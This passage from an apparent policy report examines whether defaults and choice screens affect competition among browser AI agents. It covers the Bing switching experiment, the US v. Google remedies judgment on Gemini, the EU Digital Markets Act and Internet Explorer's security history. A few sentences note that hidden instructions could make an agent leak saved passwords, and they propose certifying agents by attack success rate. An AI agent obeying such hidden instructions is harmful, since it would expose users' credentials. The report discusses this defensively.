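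The effect varied widely around that average. In 46 of the datasets the default had a clear positive effect, in ten it had no statistically significant effect, and in two it made people less likely to choose the default option. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people took them as a recommendation, or when they saw the default as something they already had and would lose by switching.

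Time pressure may explain some of the rest. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found in four experiments that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. Someone who opens a browser to look something up is probably in a hurry.

The meta-analysis supports the general claim that defaults matter, but it can't show what a choice screen would do because it compared one default with another and excluded comparisons with a forced choice.

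### Paying people to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on search engines that separates the mechanisms much better. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited desktop users in the US from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four main groups.

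| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | About 2% |
| Switch bonus | Paid people who agreed to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 31% for $1, 64% for $10 and 74% for $25 during the 14 days; 22% overall at the end |
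| Default change | Paid $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 73% during the two days, 50% after a week, 40% from the fourth week |

Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference to which one they used. Only 1.2% of the Google users who were asked moved to Bing, even with step-by-step help, so effort and inattention did not explain why the rest stayed. Among the few people who had started with Bing, 14% moved to Google.

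Trying Bing mattered much more than being asked to choose a search engine. Of the Google users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept it when the payments ended and the researchers asked them to choose. The active-choice group faced the same question, and the only difference was that they had not spent two weeks using Bing. In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

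The default-change group shows the effect of inattention. Its members had to use Bing for only two days, and nobody asked them to choose again. A month later, more people in this group than in the switch-bonus group were still using it. Of those who kept Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

Allcott and colleagues fitted the results to a model in which the share of people who use the search engine that is not the default is

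share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention to the choice, q is how much better people believe the other search engine is (negative if they think it is worse), and c is the cost of switching, spread over time. S(x) is the fraction of people whose personal leaning towards the default is weaker than x. In the example of the 100 users, φ is 0.75 and S is 0.40 under pure inattention, so the rival gets 10 users. Under pure habit, φ is zero and S rises from 0.10 to 0.40 after people try the rival. The model has no separate term for endorsement, which would be part of q.

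The estimated φ is 34%, and the estimated switching cost is less than a cent per fortnight. The median Chrome user would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. So many people are nearly indifferent between the two search engines that this 21-cent difference leads many of them to switch.

In the researchers' simulations, a choice screen on Chrome would raise Bing's share from 1.3% to 2.7%. The share would reach 18% if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good Bing was, so the choice screen would close about a twelfth of the gap. If agents behaved like search engines on Chrome, two or three of the 30 people in the example would switch to the rival agent when shown a choice screen. The rival would then have 12 or 13 users, instead of the 40 it would have if all 30 switched.

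Making Bing the default in every browser would cut Google's overall share by 39 percentage points. It would also leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with Bing. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then showing a choice screen would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. Allcott and colleagues concede that the second policy would be hard to implement.

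They also tested how much users care about quality. For some of the people who had agreed to try Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. These people rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points. That drop could be chance, though the true effect might be as large as 9 points. If people respond as little to the quality of agents, a rival with a somewhat better agent would gain few users.

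The participants were better educated and better paid than the average US adult, and all used desktop computers, where switching may be easier than on phones. One of the five researchers has done litigation consulting for Google, and three used to work at Microsoft Research.

### Search defaults on phones in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Regulators in the European Economic Area (EEA), Russia and Turkey have tried to loosen Google's hold on search. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares Google's share before and after each intervention with its share in countries that had none. Google lost less than one percentage point in the EEA and more than ten in both Russia and Turkey.

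In Russia, every Android user got a choice screen with Google and two local companies, Yandex and Mail.ru. In the EEA, only people setting up a new Android device got one, and the list of search engines kept changing. Instead of a choice screen, Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to drop contract terms that made phone makers set Google as the default, and barred it from paying them to do so. Huawei then made Yandex the default on its phones.

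Europe had also required Google to let phone makers license its Android apps without Google Search, but Google could still pay them to install Search. Decarolis and colleagues suspect these payments are why this requirement had no visible effect.

Exposure accounts for some of the gap between Russia and the EEA, but probably not most of it. In a 2023 draft, the same researchers estimated that a European choice screen on every Android phone would have lowered Google's share by about three percentage points. Russia also had Yandex, a well-known search engine that could compete with Google on quality there, while no search engine had that position across Europe. At first, search engines had to win an auction to appear on the European screen. From September 2021 the most popular ones appeared for free, so Google's largest rival in each country was always on the list, yet Google's share did not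 fall. This fits the Bing experiment, since people rarely pick a search engine they don't know, even when it is offered to them.

In its ruling on remedies, the US court that found Google to have an illegal monopoly in search declined to order choice screens, partly because nobody had shown that they increase competition among search engines (Mehta, 2025, *United States v. Google LLC*).

### Choice screens for browsers

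Browsers could be different, because many people already know which one they want. According to *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (Vasquez Duque, 2026), competition specialists assumed for more than ten years that the browser ballot Microsoft had to show in Europe from 2010 had worked.

Mozilla later commissioned an experiment, *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (Akesson, Luca and colleagues, 2023), in which 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated Windows PC or Samsung phone. A control group got the usual default, Microsoft Edge or Samsung Internet, and the other four groups saw different choice screens. In the control group, 49% expected to be using the same browser six months later, compared with 98% of those who chose for themselves. Of those who chose, 13% picked Edge or Samsung Internet.

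Most of them picked Chrome. On the screen with the least information, Chrome got about 62% of the choices and Firefox 20%. In the Bing experiment, too, people who switched after an active choice often went to the market leader. Allcott and colleagues estimate that asking every desktop user to choose a search engine would slightly raise Google's share, because more Edge users would switch to Google than Chrome users would to Bing. A choice screen tends to help the product people already know and like, which may be the dominant one.

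The design of the screen also mattered. When people saw it only after clicking on the preinstalled browser, the share who chose that browser rose from 11% to 19%. Moving from first to fourth place on the list reduced selections of Edge and Samsung Internet by 38%, but reduced selections of Chrome by only 11%, presumably because people who want Chrome look for it.

*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) objects that people may not behave in a simulation as they do on their own devices. It describes an experiment with 15 conditions on desktops and iPhones, including one that sets DuckDuckGo as the default search engine and one that offers a choice screen without Google. The researchers were still collecting data at the time.

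Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms, has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, April 2026) compared daily Firefox users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox had 113% more users on EU iPhones than it would have had without the rule, and 12% more on Android.

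Apple showed its choice screen to everyone who opened Safari on an updated iPhone. A later update showed the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default, and removed the "Not Now" button. Apple also put the newly chosen browser in Safari's place in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset phones that had Chrome as the default, and on most of them Chrome kept its place on the home screen whatever the user chose. Akesson and colleagues estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by between 33% and 68% among Android users who saw a screen. Much of the difference between the two platforms is therefore due to how few Android users saw one, though the two screens differed in too many ways to isolate any one cause.

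Much of the contrast between the 113% increase and the tiny effects on search engines comes from how the studies report their results. Firefox is a small browser on phones, so it can double its users without taking many from Safari. In the Bing experiment, active choice raised Bing's share among Google users from 0.7% to 1.9%, an increase of about 170% but only 1.2 percentage points. Doubling its users could decide whether a small browser company survives, even if a shift of one point changes the balance of power in the market very little.

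The Firefox study does not show which browsers lost users, and two of its seven authors work for Mozilla, which supplied the data. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people who choose Firefox on a choice screen are five times as likely to keep it. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of people who choose Firefox.

### Products that won without the default

A default offers limited protection to a product that people know and don't want. Chrome is an example. Windows comes with Microsoft Edge, so nearly every Windows user who has Chrome installed it themselves, yet Chrome leads Edge by a wide margin on the desktop.

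Google had unusual advantages in getting people to switch to Chrome. It could advertise on the most popular search page in the world, Chrome was free, and people could try it for an afternoon without giving up their old browser. Few companies with a new agent have all of these advantages.

Chatbots are a more recent case, and placement on phones was evidently not enough to put Gemini ahead of ChatGPT. Mehta lists agreements under which Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo distribute or promote Gemini. He also cites OpenAI's calculation that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini 7%, and Google's March 2025 estimate that people sent ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app about 140 million.

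ChatGPT's lead is consistent with the Bing experiment, because ChatGPT was the first chatbot many people used, and habit then helped it keep them. Most people have never used a browser agent. For many Chrome users, the first will be the one behind the Gemini button, so they could get into the habit of using the default before they try a rival.

Some people also use several chatbots, which weakens any default. This is less common in search, where only 6.6% of the participants in the Bing experiment did more than a tenth of their searches on a second search engine. Agents could resemble either chatbots or search, because a second agent is easy to install but the user has to give it access to their accounts again.

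Defaults can also help a newcomer. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) argues that a dominant firm's defaults usually harm users when they reach a large share of users, but that a smaller firm's narrower defaults can encourage entry and investment. Hovenkamp therefore doubts that banning defaults altogether would be wise. A small browser that came with an independent agent would give some people experience using that agent, which a choice screen cannot do.

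### Atlas and the missing experiment

OpenAI closed its Atlas browser despite having a famous name and hundreds of millions of users, which shows that a chatbot's popularity does not automatically carry over to a browser. The closure is much weaker evidence about defaults. Atlas was available only on Macs, so it never competed with Edge on Windows or Chrome on Android, and free users could not try the agent that was supposed to win them over. OpenAI was also merging its products and might have closed even a moderately successful browser for that reason.

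OpenAI's promotion for people who made Atlas their default browser was close to a repeat of the switch-bonus treatment. The share of those people who kept Atlas after the bonus ended would be better evidence about agents and habit than the closure is, but OpenAI has not published that figure.

The results for search engines may not carry over to agents. Switching search engines took almost no effort in the Bing experiment, whereas a new agent may need fresh logins and permissions, so effort could matter more. A choice screen that only installed the rival would leave most of that effort in place, and fewer than 40 of the 100 users in the example would end up with the rival even if they all knew what they wanted. An agent that stores its user's past requests may also become more useful over time, which would give people a good reason to stay with their first one. But people may give more attention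 to a product that spends their money than to a search engine. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect preset defaults to spread to chatbots and find that the economic effects of defaults are mixed even in search.

A proper test of defaults would randomly assign browser users to a built-in agent, a choice screen, or two weeks with a rival agent followed by a free choice. It would then record which agent they used for real tasks over several months. Every group would need the same paid features, or price would distort the result. Google could run this test on Chrome, and outside researchers could run a smaller version with extensions, as Allcott and colleagues did for search.

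## What do competition rules now require of agents built into browsers?

A US court order restricts the deals Google can make to get its Gemini assistant onto other companies' phones and into their browsers, but leaves Google free to build Gemini into Chrome. EU law goes further by covering Chrome's default settings, but its main duty to open features to competitors applies to operating systems, not browsers. Neither clearly requires Google to give a rival agent the same access inside Chrome as its own.

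### How Google kept its search monopoly

The Justice Department and two groups of states sued Google in 2020. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that appear with search results. This violated section 2 of the Sherman Act, the same law that Microsoft broke.

Google did this through contracts that made its products the default. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes three kinds. Agreements with Apple and Mozilla made Google the default search engine in Safari and Firefox. Agreements with Android phone makers bundled Search and Chrome with apps such as YouTube and Google Maps. Google also shared advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile carriers, on terms that formalized the exclusivity. It paid more than $26 billion for traffic in 2021.

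About half of all US searches went through the defaults that these contracts covered, according to Mehta. The defaults brought Google users and also data on what people search for and which results they click, which a search engine uses to improve its results. Of 3.7 million different phrases sampled from one week of Google and Bing searches, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing therefore had far less data for handling unusual queries. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and Google used the profits to pay for the next round of defaults.

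Another fifth of US searches came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, with Google as the default search engine. The plaintiffs never alleged that this default was illegal, which later limited what the judge could do about Gemini in Chrome.

### Generative AI in the judge's reasoning

The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness had done at the liability trial. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

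Judge Mehta extended the restrictions to generative AI because Google might do with Gemini what it had done with Search, although nobody had shown that Google had market power in generative AI. But AI companies were also raising hundreds of billions of dollars and competing hard with one another, so he thought it was safer to let Google go on paying for defaults than it would have been a few years earlier.

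The second conclusion fits phones better than browsers. A well-funded AI company can try to outbid Google for a place on a Samsung phone, but Google is not selling the Gemini button's place in Chrome.

### What the judge refused, and what he ordered

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome. In his ruling of 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order a sale, partly because the evidence did not meet the stricter test for a break-up from the Microsoft case. Google's contracts had helped it keep its monopoly, but the quality of its search engine had helped too. He also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome relies on Google's systems for account sign-in, cybersecurity, automatic updates and Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous sites. A new owner would have had to rebuild or rent all of these.

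US agencies have tried three times to break up large technology companies and lost each time, according to *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, a Law360 report on a separate case about Google's advertising technology.

The judge also declined to ban payments for defaults. If Google could not pay, he reasoned, Apple and the phone makers would probably keep Google as the default anyway, because it was the best search engine. Google would get the same traffic and save tens of billions of dollars. Small browser developers could lose income they depend on, and phones might become more expensive. He accepted that continued payments might weaken his other remedies, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

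The judge ordered Google to share data with "qualified competitors", companies that plan to compete in search or search advertising and meet data security standards. They get a one-time copy of certain information about Google's index of the web, such as which pages it holds and when Google last visited them. They also get data on searches and clicks, at least twice. For five years they can show Google's search results to their own users, for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year and a falling share after that. A chatbot company can qualify, and the judge said OpenAI should have no trouble renewing its status.

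These measures were written for people who type queries. The final judgment covers search results only for queries from "human end users" and excludes "synthetic queries". In the September ruling, that term meant made-up queries that a company might use to test its search engine. A search that an agent runs while shopping for its user does not clearly belong in either group, so a rival cannot be sure of getting Google's results for its agent.

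### The exact terms for Gemini

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025. It took effect 60 days later, in February 2026, and runs for six years. Most of its restrictions limit the conditions Google can set. Under Section III.D, for example, Google "shall not condition the licensing of Google Play" or its other apps on a company's distribution of a Google generative AI product. Google Play is the Android app store, which phone makers can hardly do without.

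| What Google might do in the US | Position under the judgment |
|---|---|
| Refuse to license Google Play or Maps unless a phone maker preloads Gemini | Barred (III.D) |
| Pay a phone maker to leave ChatGPT off its phones | Barred (III.G) |
| Pay a phone maker to preload Gemini | Allowed, but not on condition that it also places other Google products, and for one year at most (III.J, III.K) |
| Pay Mozilla to make Gemini the default AI product in Firefox | Allowed for a year, if Mozilla stays free to promote rivals and to choose differently elsewhere in the browser (III.L) |
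| Add Gemini to Chrome | No restriction |
| Make exclusive deals for Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's ChromeOS | Outside the restrictions, because the definition of "device" excludes them |

Google asked for weaker limits on Gemini than on Search. Its draft would have let it refuse Google Maps to phone makers that didn't also take Gemini. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this wording as a "semantic head fake". Google argued that Microsoft distributed its Copilot assistant in a similar way, but produced no evidence of this. The judge added that the purpose of the remedies was in any case "not to ensure that Google maintains parity with competitors".

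Google also wanted the order to cover only conditions written into an agreement. The plaintiffs pointed out that Google could then, without signing anything, refuse to license its app store to a phone maker that would not take Search. The judge sided with the plaintiffs.

Google proposed multi-year contracts with a right to leave each year. The judge instead required every agreement to end within a year, because Google's partners had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else. With a fixed end date, a company such as OpenAI or Perplexity knows when to make an offer.

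### Paying for Gemini on a phone, and adding it to Chrome

If Google pays Samsung to preload Gemini, the contract has to end within a year. Google cannot make the payment depend on Samsung also preloading Chrome or putting Gemini on its other phones. The restriction on other phones covers even those of the same model, since the judgment specifies that "two Samsung Galaxy S25s are two devices". Samsung can put Perplexity on the same phone, and Google cannot threaten Samsung's access to Google Play.

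The judgment does not stop Google from adding a Gemini button to Chrome in an update, even though the update would reach far more people than a deal for one phone. Google needs no partner and makes no payment, so there is no contract to expire and no partner to impose conditions on. The limits on deals with browser developers do not apply either, because they cover only third-party browsers, which the judgment defines as "any web browser that is not Google Chrome or another proprietary Google web browser".

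Judge Mehta knew about this gap. The plaintiffs had asked him to ban "self-preferencing", which would have stopped Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome. He refused because a court can prohibit only conduct of the same type as the conduct it found illegal, and this case was about contracts with other companies. His other reason was that AI companies commonly promote AI through their own products. Meta puts its models in Instagram and WhatsApp, Microsoft has Copilot in Edge, and Perplexity had launched its own browser.

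The legal reason is stronger than the practical comparison, which doesn't account for reach. Perplexity's browser has a tiny share of web use, while Chrome has about two thirds. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the judge's later refusal to give Google parity with Microsoft on licensing conditions.

There is still a good case for letting Google integrate Gemini. Google is far behind ChatGPT in chatbots, and a ban would have made it the only large browser maker that could not promote its own assistant. Integration also leaves one company responsible for both the browser and the agent when a security flaw needs an urgent fix. However, access to the user's logged-in session helps an agent more than a chatbot, so Google's weakness in chatbots may be a poor guide to its position in agents.

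A court could take a middle course by letting Google bundle its agent but requiring it to give rivals equal access to the browser. The Microsoft settlement took roughly this approach to Windows, but the Google judgment contains no such duty. The judge also rejected a general ban on retaliation because the proposed ban did not specify what conduct it prohibited. If Google tightened its rules for extensions and Anthropic's agent stopped working in Chrome, Anthropic could complain to the technical committee that monitors the judgment, but it would struggle to identify a clause Google had broken and would probably need to file a new lawsuit.

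Phone makers that license Chrome now get Gemini inside it, and it is unclear whether the judgment allows this. Its definition of a generative AI product includes a "feature", so a phone maker could argue that Google is making the Chrome licence conditional on distributing Gemini. Google would presumably answer that Chrome is one product and that the judge expressly declined to stop it from favouring Gemini there. Section III.N lets Google ship Search, Assistant and Gemini as a single package if the phone maker can disable the ones it does not want, but it does not mention Chrome. No court appears to have decided the point, and a ruling for the phone makers would not affect people who download Chrome themselves.

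The definition may also exclude some agents. It covers a product only if one of the product's main functions is to answer "information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics". The judge added this limit so that the order would not cover AI features in products such as Gmail and Google Photos. Gemini plainly meets the definition, but a separate Google agent that only filled in forms and bought things might not. If it didn't, Google could tie that agent to other products without violating the judgment.

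### The agreement between Apple and Google

Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its next AI models on Gemini. Section III.M of the judgment covers Apple, but it was written for deals in which Google pays to become the default. If Google paid Apple to make Gemini the default AI product in Safari or Siri, the deal could last at most a year and would have to leave Apple free to promote competitors.

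Under the January agreement, Google supplies the technology and Apple uses it to build its own product. Users deal with Siri, which is not a "GenAI Product offered by Google" in any obvious sense. The companies said the arrangement would last several years, so they evidently think the one-year limit does not apply. That seems right, but it would be harder to defend if Google gave Apple a discount for giving Gemini a better position than ChatGPT, which Apple also offers, because the judgment counts "preferential licensing terms" as a form of payment.

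The agreement could affect competition even if it is legal. Apple controls the second most used browser, Safari, and is one of the few companies that could offer an independent agent to hundreds of millions of people. If Apple builds a Safari agent on Gemini, it will still decide what the agent may do and what the user has to confirm. But a weakness in Gemini's resistance to hidden instructions could then affect agents in both Safari and Chrome, which together account for more than 80% of browsing.

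### The appeals in December 2026

The Justice Department welcomed the September 2025 ruling in *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, saying it would keep Google from using its old tactics for generative AI. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* reported in July 2026 that enforcers, including the department, were asking the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others.

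The states want a ban on payments for defaults too. In a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, they argue that without one, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its position by having a better product, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

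Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the D.C. Circuit for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. No date appears to have been announced by 5 December, and the court had apparently not yet heard argument. The judgment remains in force during the appeal, and the parties are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry it out. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's complaint that enforcers were demanding measures the judge had not intended.

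A ban on payments would make it harder for Google to get Gemini onto other companies' products, but would not affect Gemini in Chrome. It might make Chrome more important to Google, because Google does not have to pay to distribute Gemini there. If Google gets the monopoly finding overturned, the limits on both Gemini and Search will end, because they all depend on that finding.

### What the Digital Markets Act adds

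The EU can impose duties of this kind without first winning a monopoly case. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates large companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services, and they must then follow a fixed list of rules. In September 2023 it designated Google's parent company, Alphabet, for services that include Search, Android and Chrome.

Article 6(3) requires a gatekeeper to let users easily uninstall apps from its operating system, unless an app is essential to the device and no other company could supply it separately. The gatekeeper must also let users change default settings that steer them to its own services. This second duty expressly covers web browsers, so it could apply to a Gemini button in Chrome if the button counts as a default setting. The right to uninstall lets an Android user remove Chrome, but does not clearly let the user keep Chrome and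 remove the agent.

Under Article 6(7), the interoperability rule, a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. On Android, this could help a rival assistant respond to a spoken wake word or act inside other apps. But the rule covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not browsers, so a company whose agent runs as an extension in desktop Chrome cannot use it to demand the access that Gemini has. The company would have to rely on Article 6(6), a vaguer rule that prohibits a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between services they reach through its platform.

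In January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding to specify what Article 6(7) requires of Google on Android, and aimed to reach a decision within six months. The proceeding focused on giving other AI companies equally effective access to the features that Gemini uses. Google replied that Android was already open and that further rules could harm users' privacy and security.

The Act allows for that objection. A gatekeeper may limit interoperability to protect the integrity of its system, but the measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper must justify them. Article 6(4) separately allows, on similar conditions, measures that help users protect their security when using other companies' apps and app stores.

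None of this has yet been tried on Google's browser agent, auto browse, because Google offers it only in the US and India. The Commission may have a chance to set terms before Europeans get used to the agent, a chance the American court did not have with search. The rules could also be one reason Google has not launched it in Europe, though Google has not said so.

### Telling a security reason from a pretext

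A company could successfully defend a restriction in the US but fail to defend the same one in the EU, because the burden of proof differs. In an American monopoly case, the plaintiff has to rebut the company's technical justification, which the government failed to do over Microsoft's override of users' default browser. In the EU, the gatekeeper has to justify the restriction.

If a rival's agent asked to use the passwords saved in Chrome, Google would have a sound reason not to hand them over as text, because a hidden instruction could make the agent send them to an attacker. But Chrome could fill in the password itself once the user approved, without showing it to the rival's model. The risk of theft is much smaller that way, so it would not justify a refusal. If Google let its own agent sign in this way but not rivals' agents, it would need another reason for the difference.

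Comparing how a company treats itself and its rivals is a good first check, but it can mislead. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple to open several iPhone features, including notifications, to other companies' devices. Apple's own watch already displays a user's notifications, so this looks like simple equal treatment. But Apple objected that other companies would receive personal information that even Apple does not see. If so, equal access would leave users with less privacy than before. It would be better to require rivals to protect the information in the same way, and to refuse access to those that can't.

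A fair test would require the browser's owner to name the attack it fears and explain how the restriction prevents it. The owner would also have to publish a standard that rivals can meet, apply it to its own agent, and give any rival that passes access within a fixed time. The restriction would look like a pretext if the standard changed after a rival had met it, if the owner's product were exempt, or if the restriction came just after a competitor's launch rather than a security incident. A ban on listing a rival agent as the default would also look suspicious, since a name in a menu exposes no data.

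Someone other than the owner should decide whether a rival meets the security standards. Under the data-sharing part of the Google judgment, a technical committee of five experts recommends the standards, and the plaintiffs approve them and certify each competitor. The security exception in the 2002 settlement, by contrast, let Microsoft apply its own standards.

Google asked that competitors renew their certification every year, because a company might qualify and then misuse people's search data. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits when there was cause for suspicion. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with Google and required yearly renewal, since an audit might come only after the data had leaked. However, the judge left decisions about individual rivals to the plaintiffs.

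Agents would be harder to certify than companies that receive search data because they change every few weeks and none resists every hidden instruction. A standard that allowed no successful attacks would exclude every agent, including Google's. A certifier could instead require a rival's attack success rate (the share of test attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wanted) to be no higher than Gemini's on the same tests. That would prevent discrimination, but it would not make either agent safe. If Gemini's rate is too high for an agent that can use saved passwords, the consistent response is to deny both agents access to those passwords until they improve.

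## Did browser security improve under dominance or under rivalry?

Browser security improved under both dominance and rivalry. Microsoft let Internet Explorer stagnate for years after beating Netscape, and promised existing Windows users a new version only once Firefox was winning some of them. But Microsoft also began its biggest security programme while it was dominant, and Google has kept strengthening Chrome's security since taking the lead. Studies also disagree about whether competition makes software makers fix flaws faster, mainly because they measure different kinds of competition.

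### Five years of Internet Explorer 6

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and the next major version in October 2006. In between, Internet Explorer's share of the browser market peaked at about 90%.

ActiveX was one of the browser's main weaknesses. The browser restricted what ordinary scripts on a page could do, but an ActiveX control could do almost anything the user could do on the computer. Attackers could trick people into accepting a malicious control or exploit a flaw in a legitimate one.

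In June 2004, attackers broke into web servers, including some that hosted financial sites, and added their own code to the pages. Just viewing those pages in Internet Explorer could install a program that recorded what the user typed. Some security consultants began recommending Firefox or Opera instead.

Schneier, in *Internet Explorer Sucks*, cited a count of the days in 2004 when each browser had a publicly known, unpatched flaw that attackers could exploit remotely. Internet Explorer had such a flaw for 98% of the year, Opera for 17% and Firefox for 15%. More than half of Firefox's vulnerable days came from a flaw that affected only Macs.

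Brian Krebs of the Washington Post made a similar count for 2006. TaoSecurity's *Brian Krebs on Internet Explorer Vulnerability Window* (2007) quotes his finding that code for attacking critical, unpatched flaws in Internet Explorer was publicly available for 284 days, compared with nine for Firefox. iTnews' *Internet Explorer 'unsafe' for 284 days in 2006* (2007) reports that criminals were using such flaws to steal personal and financial data on at least 98 days.

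The two counts use different definitions, so they don't show whether Internet Explorer improved between 2004 and 2006. Attackers and researchers probably also looked harder at the browser most people used. But Microsoft alone decided how quickly to fix a flaw once it was public.

Bundling contributed to the delay because Microsoft planned to release its next browser with its next version of Windows, so any delay to Windows also held up the browser. Thurrott (2010), in *Internet Explorer 7 Preview*, recalls that Microsoft firmly ruled out any earlier browser changes beyond the security improvements in an update to Windows XP. Gates reversed this in February 2005, three months after Mozilla released Firefox 1.0, and promised Internet Explorer 7 for Windows XP.

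*Gates: IE7 to Debut Before Longhorn* (BetaNews, 2005) linked the reversal to security threats and the loss of users to Firefox. In a Microsoft blog post titled *IE7*, Dean Hachamovitch, who ran the browser team, credited customers and business partners and summed up their message as "We want more, sooner." Both explanations are plausible, because complaints matter more when customers can leave. Users then waited another 20 months for the new version.

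### What pressed Microsoft to act in 2002

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo called "Trustworthy computing". In a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted the memo in full. Internet Explorer had no serious competitor at the time, so rivalry between browsers cannot explain the memo.

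Microsoft did face competition in web servers. In 2001, its server software was attacked by Code Red and Nimda, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer). Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that the worms made some customers rethink using that software. They had an alternative in Apache, a free web server with about twice Microsoft's market share.

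Large customers complained too. John Gilligan, who controlled a technology budget of $6 billion a year as chief information officer of the US Air Force, warned Microsoft that it could lose his business. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) describes the memo as a response to criticism from the Air Force and others.

Gilligan's threat had limits. The Air Force considered open-source software and weighed the cost of switching, according to TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004), but it stayed with Microsoft. Unlike home users of Internet Explorer, it still had bargaining power because it bought so much. SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m* reports that the Air Force was spending more on patching its systems than on the software, and that Gilligan made security the priority in negotiating a contract worth about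 $500 million.

Microsoft was also about to launch .NET, a platform for programs that work over the internet, and Gates feared that people would not adopt it unless they trusted Microsoft's software. Even a monopolist can lose sales if customers put off buying its next product. Fisher (2002), in *Gates: Security Over Features*, presented the memo as an effort to repair the company's reputation before the launch.

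Cherry (2002) pointed out in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* that the Trustworthy Computing initiative was Microsoft's third on security in a year, so sceptics had some grounds for doubt. But it led to real work. Gates had 7,000 programmers spend February 2002 looking for security holes in Windows. Microsoft moved to a regular monthly schedule for patches in 2003, and in 2008 it published the process its developers used to build security into each stage of their work.

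Internet Explorer benefited slowly, and its security record was still dismal in 2004, two years after the memo. Microsoft was barely developing the browser, so better methods for writing new software could do little for it.

### The monoculture argument and its critics

In September 2003, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk (Geer, Pfleeger et al., 2003). They compared computing to farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if every farmer grows the same crop. When nearly all computers share the same flaws, an attack that works on one works on nearly all of them, and attackers don't have to guess what software a worm will encounter as it spreads. Backup computers don't help if they have the same flaw.

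Browser diversity makes a catastrophe less likely without reducing the average damage. Suppose 100 offices use the same browser, and each year there is a 10% chance that an attack disables it everywhere. All 100 offices then fail about once a decade, an average of 10 a year. If 50 of them switch to a second browser with its own, independent 10% risk, the average is still 10 a year, but the chance of losing all 100 in the same year falls from 10% to 1%. The chance of losing exactly 50 is 18%.

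Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer its main programs on other systems. Their case against Microsoft's code was weaker. They estimated that its operating systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competitors', but they based this on the amount of code instead of counting flaws. Their publisher was also a trade group that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case.

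Microsoft's usual defence was that popular software attracts more attacks, as CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* reported. That argument hardly supports having one dominant product. Popularity also cannot be the whole explanation, because Apache was more popular than Microsoft's web server, yet Code Red and Nimda hit Microsoft's, as Bruce Ediger noted in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Murphy (2003) in *Re: CyberInsecurity*. Code quality and default settings must matter too.

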